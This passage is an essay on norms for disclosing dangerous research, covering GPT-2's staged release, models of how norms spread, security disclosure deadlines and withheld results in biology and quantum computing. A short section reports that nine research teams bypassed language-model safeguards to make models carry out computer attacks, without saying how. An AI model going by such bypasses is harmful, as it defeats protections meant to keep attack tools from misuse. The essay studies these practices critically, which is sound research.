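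Leahy himself later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build a model like GPT-3 and give it away. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* accepted that future models might be very dangerous. It said the group would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it had one, because nobody could know what such a system might do. But GPT-3 had been in use for some time without catastrophe, so the group saw a chance for researchers without much money to do safety work on models of that size before truly dangerous ones arrived. The group also thought OpenAI had done over 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build.

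EleutherAI's argument is mostly about direct effects, but it shares Shlegeris's premise that today's models are fairly harmless and later ones may not be. Shlegeris concluded from this that researchers should practise holding models back while the stakes are low, whereas EleutherAI concluded that they should study models freely while they still can.

In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues already wanted it to be the norm for anyone who adopted a more restrictive practice to state the reasons publicly, so that others could evaluate them. They worried that companies would use the risk of misuse as an excuse when their real motive was competition. Their model was the debate among biologists over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat.

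Crootof, who co-wrote the report, later explained how this could build a norm. A lab can describe what its system does and why it is withholding it. Outsiders can then compare the stated risk with what the lab stands to gain commercially. If the reason is laughable, they can say so, and other labs learn from the criticism what counts as a good reason. She called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" and credited it with starting such a discussion, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold.

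A lab can set this example of giving reasons whether it publishes or withholds, so researchers do not need to agree first about how dangerous a model is. The value of the example also depends less on forecasts. In the 2024 essay excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark said he had come to prefer a few policy ideas that would be good in any future over a confident bet on one. He was not writing about disclosure in particular, but a habit of giving reasons seems to be that kind of idea, since it would be useful whether dangerous models were two years away or twenty. A habit of withholding is a larger bet, because researchers lose access in every year that the danger does not arrive.

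The five premises therefore don't determine which norm a researcher should try to set. The researcher also has to judge how people ought to handle dangerous cases when they arise, and the disagreement over risks that Whittlestone and Ovadya described affects that judgement. Someone who mainly fears malicious users and someone who mainly fears a few powerful companies could accept all five premises and still set opposite examples.

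### Which premises the critics reject

Many of OpenAI's critics in 2019 thought withholding GPT-2 was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. A doctoral student interviewed by Shevlane compared language models to nuclear energy and said that nobody can really hold back technological progress. *OpenGPT-2*, the post by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announcing the Brown replica, noted that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy.

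These critics deny that a visible choice changes what other researchers do, or at least doubt that it influences enough of them. They were right that the delay for GPT-2 would be short. That does not refute Shlegeris, because he did not claim that the delay would stop anyone from using such a model. To answer him, a critic would have to show that researchers will ignore the example in later cases too, or that later models will be so easy to copy that what most researchers do won't matter. The second claim was already doubtful by 2020, because far fewer people could afford to train a GPT-3 than a GPT-2.

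Other critics, including Rowan Zellers of the Grover team, thought OpenAI was underestimating the harm of keeping models from researchers. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, another essay in The Gradient, accepted that society should control some dangerous technologies by limiting access, but argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and would hold back progress. This is a serious objection to withholding a model from everyone, but it is weaker against a norm of sharing the model with vetted researchers first.

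Many academics who worked on language thought GPT-2 was a bad place to begin. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Someone who believes this can accept that dangerous models are coming and that labs copy each other, and still expect the example to backfire because other labs would learn that a safety warning is good publicity. The premise about low stakes has a weakness here, because a mistake does less harm when the model is less dangerous, but onlookers also find it harder to believe that the lab is sincere.

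The latest criticism comes from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, labs could prepare only by practising on existing systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, a lab can learn from how people use each model and has less need to rehearse on a harmless one.

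Fortune (2025) took the post as an admission that some of the critics of 2019 had been right, and reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. The staged release fits the gradual view fairly well, since OpenAI could learn from each version before releasing the next. The staff who wanted to change norms only needed to think that models would become dangerous sooner than researchers could change their habits, which could happen without a sudden jump.

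Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, defended the early start in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that AI was improving exponentially, so people who wait until they can see the harm will always act too late. He thought it would be dangerous to conclude from GPT-2 only that OpenAI had looked silly, without working out why the decision was a mistake. His argument supports the premises that the danger will come later and that norms form slowly, but it doesn't rebut the objection from academics who accepted that some model would eventually justify caution and thought OpenAI had picked the wrong one.

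## How do norms about disclosure form, spread and fail?

Many academics thought GPT-2 was the wrong model to start with, but people can also fail to follow an example they approve of because each is waiting for others to move first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled how this happens by giving each person in a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his main example, a riot, one person will break a window alone and another will join in only once 50 people are rioting. A person's threshold depends on what they stand to gain or lose by acting, so two people can have the same threshold for very different reasons.

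### Ten labs and one missing follower

Suppose ten labs are deciding whether to let outsiders test their models before release. One lab will do it regardless, a second will do it once one other lab does, a third needs to see two, and so on up to a lab that waits for all nine others. The first lab starts, the second follows, then the third, and so on until all ten take part. If the second lab instead needed to see two others take part, the first lab would be the only one to do so, because no other lab would join after seeing just one.

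| Round | Labs taking part, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Labs taking part, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but nine labs that would have allowed the tests now don't. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition. For all the labs to join, there must be more than n labs with a threshold of n or lower at every stage, where n is the number already taking part. In the altered group, only one lab has a threshold of 1 or lower, so the process stops once that lab has joined.

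The effect of a gap depends on where it falls. If one lab's threshold had risen from 8 to 9 instead, eight labs would still have joined. The first few followers therefore matter more than the last few, and a lab that wants to set a norm may do well to recruit a partner before it announces anything. In the altered group, all ten labs would join again if one of the labs with threshold 2 agreed to start alongside the first lab.

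Granovetter warned against guessing people's attitudes from what a group ends up doing. Someone who saw only the results would think that the first ten labs believed in outside testing and the other ten did not, though the two groups are almost identical. Similarly, the releases by Salesforce and the Brown students in 2019 are weak evidence of how many researchers would have accepted a norm of delay if more labs had adopted it first.

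For a norm to spread, labs must also be able to see each other's choices. Announcing a delay adds to the number of labs known to be holding back work, but quietly dropping a paper doesn't, because nobody outside the lab knows the paper existed. Openness has an advantage here because every published paper is a visible example of publishing.

Real organizations don't follow thresholds as exactly as these ten labs do. Macy and Evtushenko replaced fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that members could join early by chance or drop out after joining. They found that a little randomness made groups, especially large ones, much less sensitive to a single gap in thresholds. The effect would be weaker for ten labs. At the milder of the two levels of randomness they mainly used, a lab that wants two others to join first has about a 12% chance of joining in any round when only one has. The lab that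 started alone has about the same chance of dropping out.

### What a lab risks by going first

A lab's threshold depends partly on what it would lose if nobody followed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all writing from OpenAI, asked when a company has reason to be careful if its competitors might not be. Being careful, for them, includes delaying a release until there is evidence that it is safe. Suppose two labs are racing, and one of them values the outcomes like this:

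| | Competitor tests its model | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests its model | 6 | 0 |
| Lab rushes | 8 | 2 |

Let p be the probability this lab assigns to its competitor testing. The lab expects 6p from testing and 8p + 2(1 − p), or 6p + 2, from rushing, so rushing is better by 2 however much the lab trusts its competitor. But suppose customers or regulators punish a lab that rushes alone, so that it gets 4 instead of 8. Rushing is then worth 2p + 2, and testing is better if p is above one half. If testing alone is also worth 1 instead of 0, testing is better if p is above just one third.

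Askell and colleagues conclude that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more from shared caution, lose less by being cautious alone, gain less by rushing alone, and suffer more when everyone rushes. These conditions help to explain the caution of Hugging Face and AI21 in 2019. Both expected to hold back their models for only a few months, so they risked little. The conditions may also explain why such restraint is harder between close competitors, who gain more from a small head start.

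A company that shows it is being careful gives others a reason to be careful too, which can build further trust. A loss of trust can reinforce itself in the same way. Askell and colleagues admit that their model assumes companies can tell whether a competitor has cooperated. This is often untrue of disclosure, because outsiders can see that a lab has withheld a model but can't easily tell whether it did so out of caution or to protect a product.

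### When a minority wins

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority could overturn a convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept entering a different one.

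In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and the new name's final share ranged from 72% to 100%. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one but succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

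The threshold for AI labs may not be exactly a quarter. Centola and colleagues say the figure is not universal, and in their simulations it rose when people remembered more past rounds. Their experiment also penalized people for disagreeing with their partner and gave nobody a financial reason to prefer one name to the other, whereas a lab may gain users and citations by publishing while others hold back. The experiment is more useful as a guide to how such a change unfolds. Advocates of a new practice may persuade almost nobody for a long time and then win quickly, so slow early progress is not good evidence that they will fail.

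The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe a similar pattern among governments in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They divide the life of a norm into emergence, a "norm cascade" and internalization, and argue that people have different motives at each stage. Norm entrepreneurs, the term Crootof used for OpenAI, first try to persuade others of something they believe in. During the cascade, many governments adopt the norm because they care what other governments think of them. Eventually officials take it for granted and stop debating it.

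Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a cascade seldom began before about a third of states had adopted a norm. They added that some states matter more than others, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The few companies that train the most powerful models are in a similar position in AI. AI21's deference to its colleagues in 2019 looks like a motive typical of the cascade stage, but the labs that deferred in this way were a tiny part of the field.

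### How security researchers got a deadline

Computer security shows how an example can turn into a fixed rule. In the 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw in a program could report it privately, but the company might ignore the report for years. If the researcher published it at once, attackers learned about the flaw before users had a fix. As a compromise, the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, gave each company 90 days before publishing.

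Google Project Zero (2019) states its 90-day deadline when it first reports a flaw to a company. If the company releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes them when the 90 days run out, so the company knows that delay will not keep the flaw secret. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90-Day Disclosure Policy* quotes Google's figure that companies were fixing 97.7% of the flaws within the deadline by January 2020. There is no comparison group, so better security teams may explain some of the improvement.

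Project Zero has changed its rules several times while keeping its 90-day deadline. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days to publish details even when a fix came early. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publicly announces each report of a flaw within about a week of making it, but withholds the technical details. He wanted to shorten the time between a supplier's fix and users being able to install it, because the makers of finished products often take months to pass fixes on. The trial was still running in late 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of open cases, includes flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

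One organization can enforce a norm of eventual disclosure by disclosing information itself. Project Zero did not need other companies to agree to its deadline, because it already had the information and could publish it if they were slow. A norm of withholding needs the cooperation of everyone who could publish the same thing, so an AI lab that wants others to withhold models cannot enforce it alone. Even in security, not everyone thinks a powerful company's example is enough. A commentator in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* praised Google's use of soft power but thought that lasting change would require government regulation.

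### A moratorium and a failed redaction

Biologists have tried restraint both before experiments and before publication. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until the hazards had been assessed. The eleven signatories, who included leading researchers in the field, were already committed to the request. Researchers appear to have complied.

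In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter physical and biological containment for riskier experiments, but that researchers should not yet do a few kinds of experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. Within two years, a voluntary request had become a condition of funding. Crootof has suggested similarly making AI research grants and government contracts conditional on a thorough risk assessment.

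Asilomar is a better precedent for pausing research than for keeping results secret. The biologists postponed experiments but did not withhold findings from experiments they had already done. Their field was also fairly small, everyone expected the pause to end, and a funder could enforce the rules on most of the laboratories involved.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began much later in the research process. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. In December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. The journals waited while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed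 them, but nobody found a workable one in time.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The next month the board considered revised versions of the two papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting about a year. The American government also told its agencies to review risky projects they funded, to find problems earlier. The attempt to redact the papers had come after the work was finished and reviewed, when the authors could point to public health officials who wanted the details. The dispute did not settle the matter for biology. Partnership on AI notes that in 2018 a journal published a method for making horsepox virus, although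 microbiologists feared that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

### Panels, recommendations and impact statements in AI

At a dinner that Partnership on AI and OpenAI held in March 2019, guests acted as an imaginary company's review panel and had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, data and trained model from research projects. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the cases, which included major advances in generating video and in finding software flaws automatically. Many guests thought it was easier to prevent harm when planning a project than after finishing it. They also thought a review could usually only delay a result, because other labs would probably reach it soon.

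After the dinner, 20 of the researchers who attended answered a short survey. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field became less open, everyone should follow the same standards instead of each organization designing its own. This small group can't represent the field, but their answer fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided that others do.

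Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, which the organization could not enforce. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, and their managers to consider those consequences earlier and commend people who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to judge how well papers deal with consequences, and to set up a separate review based on risk. The proposal to commend people addresses the problem that researchers who find a reason not to publish usually get nothing for it.

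NeurIPS had more leverage because researchers wanted their papers accepted. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement on their work's broader impact. Zhang and colleagues report that it also rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. Those four were among more than 9,000 submissions that year. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included questions about harm. A conference also acts late, as the flu journals did, because many authors post their papers online before review ends and a rejection does not remove those copies.

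A company can review a paper internally and stop it before anyone outside has seen it. Partnership on AI thinks internal reviews help companies to understand risks and reassure their staff, but it lists several ways they can go wrong. Researchers may avoid a slow process, so it suggests a quick route for low-risk work. Small organizations may lack the resources to run reviews. Reviewers may lean towards publication because it helps the company's reputation, or towards secrecy because it protects an advantage or feels safer. Internal reviews also do little to spread a norm unless the company publishes its reasoning, because other labs can't otherwise see how it made its decisions.

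Other industries have had mixed results from regulating themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice among them. People generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose serious penalties.

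### Why AI research resists such norms

AI research lacks most of what helped the biologists in 1974. Hundreds of organizations publish at its main conferences, and no single funder pays for most of their work. The biologists could describe the experiments they wanted to postpone, whereas AI researchers would often have to choose a level of ability above which to postpone work. That is hard when progress comes in small steps, as the reaction to GPT-2 showed. The field has also moved quickly, and Partnership on AI says this has left it less time to develop its practices than biosecurity or computer security had.

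Careers and institutions reward publishing. Partnership on AI gives some plausible examples:

- A researcher delays a discovery to prevent misuse, and somebody else gets the credit.
- A team withholds its training data, and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require public data.
- A team finds a risk halfway through a project, but its funding depends on releasing everything.
- A talented young researcher chooses an employer with no internal review because it will let her publish more.

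Some of these problems have practical remedies. A researcher can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the paper, to prove later that the paper existed at the time, without revealing its contents in the meantime. A conference can accept a paper and agree to publish it later. Both remedies would work better if employers gave delayed papers as much weight as public ones, which the community would also have to agree on.

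The people who most want a disclosure norm may not be the ones who have to follow it. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* describes largely positive reactions to OpenAI's decision among people who worked on AI policy, even though they did not necessarily think the model was very risky. Many machine learning researchers thought the decision was damaging the openness that let them check each other's work. Some researchers might evade a norm they see as an imposition. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered whether stricter publication rules would create a "black market" for AI research.

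Researchers were open to some kinds of restraint, however. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% supported review before publication, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. The question described this review as a norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing, which someone could support while still expecting to publish nearly everything. Respondents also trusted scientific associations more than technology companies to shape AI in the public interest, which suggests that they might have accepted outside reviewers more readily than a company's example. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

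### What authors do when the danger is obvious

Recent papers on AI systems that attack computers offer a more direct test of behaviour. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that presented such systems between 2023 and 2026. The systems use a language model to choose and carry out the steps of an attack. Security professionals use them for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. A criminal could use the same software without permission, so the work is "dual use", or useful for both protection and harm.

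| What the paper reported | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Controls to keep the experiment itself safe | 49 |
| The possibility of dual use | 31 |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 |
| Release of the code, or of prompts for attacks | 27 |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 4 |

Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the authors restricted access, reported a flaw to someone who could fix it, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice on securing a computer raises the total from 8 to 17. Of the 31 papers that recognized dual use, 15 reported no countermeasure of any kind. Authors who released their code or prompts were more likely to mention dual use than those who did not, by 19 papers to 12. Mentioning the danger seems to have become common without doing much to restrain release.

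The older security norm of telling vendors about flaws may have survived better than any newer norm. Only one of the 54 papers reported finding previously unknown flaws in ordinary software, and its authors told the vendors. Nine teams bypassed a language model's safeguards to make it carry out attacks, and none reported telling the company that ran the model. One case is too few to show that the older norm is reliable, but the lack of any such report from the nine teams suggests that researchers don't yet expect each other to tell companies about these bypasses. Three other teams did contact AI companies about dangerous abilities they had seen.

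These counts cover only what authors reported. In another 23 papers, the authors didn't say whether their code was available, and some of them may have kept it private out of caution. Happe and Cito also work in the field they studied, and one of the two papers from which they traced later work was their own. They used two language models to check how they had categorized the papers, and reviewed every disagreement.

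Most of the 54 papers appeared before six leading security conferences adopted their ethics rules for 2026. All six now reserve the right to reject a paper that does not comply, which gives the rules more force than Partnership on AI's recommendations. Two of them, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require a separate ethics section, which only 20 of the papers had. Happe and Cito doubt that this will change much, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might suffer harm. USENIX Security goes further and asks authors to list their safeguards, but authors who offer none may list the remaining risks instead.

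## Does publishing a dangerous result while withholding the method work, and do others copy it?

Some research teams publish a claim and the evidence for it but withhold the method or share it only with people they have vetted. An attempt to do this with the bird flu papers failed in 2012. Since 2025, researchers in biology, quantum computing and computer security have tried it again, and some have asked others to do the same.

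### A vetted library for protein data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the gene of a dangerous protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) showed that AI could help someone get past these checks. The Microsoft-led team used protein-design software to rewrite 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants, which existed only as computer files. The screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers told the programs' makers and helped them improve the software. The improved programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work.

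Some variants still got through, and the full data would show which ones. *Science* therefore published the findings without the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material and controls access to it. IBBIS sorts the files into tiers by hazard, checks who each applicant is and why they want access, and requires approved applicants to sign a use agreement. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this work. The arrangement also has rules for lifting restrictions later and for passing the files to another organization if IBBIS closes.

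In 2012 the flu journals had no organization like IBBIS to turn to. But IBBIS can offer only limited protection, because the researchers used openly available design tools. A skilled person could produce similar variants, though they would still not know which variants the improved programs miss.

Microsoft presented the arrangement as a model for other hazardous research. *Science*'s agreement to it may matter more than Microsoft's example, because the journal deals with many authors and can offer the next team the same terms. So far the journal has applied these terms to one paper and has not made them a policy.

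### Google's hidden circuit

Google made a more explicit attempt to start a norm of partial disclosure, though in quantum computing rather than AI. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys that protect Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 31 March 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the units in which a quantum computer stores information, would be enough. That is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. A machine that had done half of the calculation in advance could find a key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might redirect a payment before it went through.

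The saving came from a better circuit, the sequence of operations the machine would carry out. Google's team had published its earlier circuits for breaking encryption in full. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Craig Gidney (2026) recalls that he found the improvement in 2025 and meant to publish it too, but met objections that doing so might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the resources the attack would need and withhold the circuit, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the team had it.

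A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Google used one to show that it had a circuit of a stated size for the step of the attack that takes the most computation, without revealing the circuit.

To make the proof, Babbush and colleagues wrote a program that ran the hidden circuit on about 9,000 test cases. The program generated these cases from the circuit's own data, so the team could not pick ones it knew the circuit would get right. They wanted a proof rather than just a number for two reasons. If people overestimated the resources needed for an attack, they might put off replacing vulnerable encryption. And because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, an unsupported claim could itself do damage.

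Babbush and colleagues compared their choice to coordinated disclosure in computer security, where researchers often wait longer to publish flaws that are hard to fix. The comparison is only partly apt because, unlike the flaws Project Zero reports, this one had no single supplier who could fix it, and Google's announcement gave no date for releasing the circuits.

In that announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said they had consulted the American government and hoped their approach would become a model for the field. They urged other research teams to do the same as Google. In the paper, Babbush and colleagues also criticized their own profession, writing that quantum researchers gain prestige by finding better attacks on encryption but treat discussing the consequences as taboo.

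### Sixty-three days

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of Inria, a French public research institute, released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which explained how to build circuits that need similar resources. The replication window is the time from an announcement until others independently reproduce and release the withheld part. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (a CRQC is a quantum computer able to break the encryption in use today), Marin Ivezic (2026) counts 63 days for Google's circuits. That is about half of Shevlane's lowest estimate for GPT-2.

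The table gives the size of each circuit for the step that Google's proof covered. The figures come from *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (September 2026), which also presents its own circuit. Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version with fewer qubits | At most 1,191 | At most 2.90 |
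| Schrottenloher, version with fewer qubits | 1,208 | About 2.59 |
| Google, version with fewer gates | At most 1,441 | At most 2.30 |
| Schrottenloher, version with fewer gates | 1,462 | About 2.06 |
| September paper | 1,419 | 1.36 |

Schrottenloher needed slightly more qubits and about 10% fewer gates than the upper limits Google published. The three teams counted gates and checked for errors in different ways, so small differences mean little. Google also did not publish its actual qubit and gate counts, so later researchers cannot tell exactly how much they have improved on its work.

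Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained how he had done it. Circuits for different problems share basic parts, such as those for addition and multiplication. Four months before the announcement, Google's researchers had published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper about an unrelated quantum algorithm. Anyone who read it with the new problem in mind could work out the main idea. The team knew this and had not expected the secret to last the year.

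Gidney thinks such secrets would fail even without a trail of earlier papers. Announcing that you have a solution and won't share it draws attention, which in a field as small as quantum computing could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Others also no longer have to wonder whether a solution exists before looking for one. Criminals or hostile governments can learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concluded that the benefits of withholding were negligible and that "We should just publish openly."

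His point about attention has some support. Gidney said that Google's paper had led directly to a public challenge to improve the same kind of circuit, and by September *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) was describing an open competition to do that. But Schrottenloher had already co-written the paper that held the published record for using the fewest qubits on this problem, so he would probably have kept working on it even without the publicity. A vetting committee would also have approved an expert like him. As with GPT-2, the people best able to copy the work were respectable researchers who saw no reason to keep someone else's secret.

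In April, the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the software behind Google's proof that let it produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. According to Ivezic, the forged proof was for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, which is absurd. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits stresses in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that the bugs did not affect the scientific claims. Still, people who could not see the circuit had to trust Google's code, which was unsafe to rely on for a few weeks.

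Two months of secrecy didn't protect anyone's money, because no existing machine could run the circuit. The secret could have prevented a theft only if it had lasted until somebody built such a machine, which may take years.

### Oratomic publishes in full

On the same day as Google's announcement, a start-up called Oratomic did the opposite and published its method. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail a proposed design for a quantum computer made of individually trapped atoms, including the error-correcting codes. In 10 days, a machine with about 26,000 atoms might find a key of the kind Bitcoin uses. That is too slow to intercept a payment but fast enough to empty an old account whose public key is already visible. Quanta Magazine (2026) noted that neither company had hardware that could break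 encryption.

Oratomic also defended its decision in a statement. According to Ivezic, the company argued that withholding the results would slow the whole field, and that credible figures give researchers, industry and governments a better basis for planning than speculation.

The two papers are less opposed than they look, because Cain and colleagues used Google's figures to estimate how long their machine would take to break this kind of encryption, as Ivezic also points out in *10,000 Qubits to Run Shor's Algorithm* (2026). Google had said that people could plan their defences from the resources an attack would need, without seeing the circuit, and Oratomic's use of the figures suggests it was right. Partial disclosure informed people in this case but failed to keep the secret.

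### Did other quantum researchers follow Google?

Before the announcement, experts disagreed about what to publish. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the cryptographer Nadia Heninger strongly objected to withholding such results. She told him that her field had debated this for decades and had firmly settled on publishing after a waiting period, often 90 days. She persuaded him that teams with better attacks should probably disclose them.

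Google's announcement made him less sure. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he compared it to the work of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction needed. They did not publish the answer, although physicists had published their latest results on fission only a year before. He wondered whether quantum computing would soon reach the same point.

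The researchers who took up Google's problem published openly. Schrottenloher posted his code as well as his paper, *ECDSA.Fail* is an open competition, and the September paper describes its own circuit. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited several papers from that year on the same problem, including one estimating that a machine with 20,000 qubits of another type would need 26 days. Google's request seems to have had very little effect on what these researchers published.

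Ivezic expects other labs to become more secretive because of Google's failure. He agrees with Gidney that open publication is better, but thinks company lawyers and security officials will conclude that a lab should announce nothing. Schrottenloher had an announcement, exact figures and earlier papers to work from, and a silent lab gives its rivals none of these. Ivezic's examples of successful silence are decades old. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised the main ideas of modern public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. IBM discovered an important code-breaking technique in 1974 and kept it quiet at the American government's request until outsiders rediscovered it in the late 1980s.

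Ivezic says he has heard rumours that companies are already withholding results but cannot confirm them. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he runs a consulting firm that advises clients on quantum threats. His prediction is hard to test because outsiders can't tell a lab that is hiding a result from one that has found nothing. For the same reason, withholding results doesn't spread easily as a norm, though companies may each choose it for their own reasons.

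### Anthropic delays and then publishes in full

Anthropic has handled its cryptography discoveries differently, keeping them secret briefly and then publishing them in full. Its first major case was HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. The American standards agency NIST was considering HAWK as a standard because it was meant to resist quantum computers, and experts had spent two years looking for flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected users, found a much faster attack in 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

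Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June. It also gave advance copies to the American government and companies in the industry, and asked academics to check the findings. When it published, it released the full technical details with working demonstration code, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). In CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*, Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor called the discovery proof that NIST's review process works.

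This was an easy case because HAWK was not in use, so the attack endangered no one, and because NIST publishes its candidates so that people will try to break them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not settled the harder question of what researchers should do when a model finds a flaw in encryption that people already rely on. It said academics, governments and companies would all need to help answer it.

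The same post briefly described attacks on weakened versions of several other ciphers and promised full details later. Anthropic said it was waiting because it had not finished checking the results, though to outsiders the delay could look like a safety measure. The model had found one attack in a week, but two researchers had needed nearly a month to confirm it. Labs may more often have claims they can't yet confirm, and outsiders will struggle to tell these from claims a lab considers dangerous.

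Anthropic's second case went less smoothly. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main new standards for resisting quantum computers. One paper described an attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the company had again shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the American government. The attack is far from practical because it would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

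Part of the secret leaked before publication. Researchers learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. Over the weekend before publication, many of the attendees appeared online as members of a "Cryptographic Incident Review Group", with no clear explanation of its purpose. For days people speculated that an AI company was withholding a discovery that would make modern cryptography useless. The visible preparations caused more alarm than the result deserved, although Anthropic's plan was meant to give experts time to judge it calmly.

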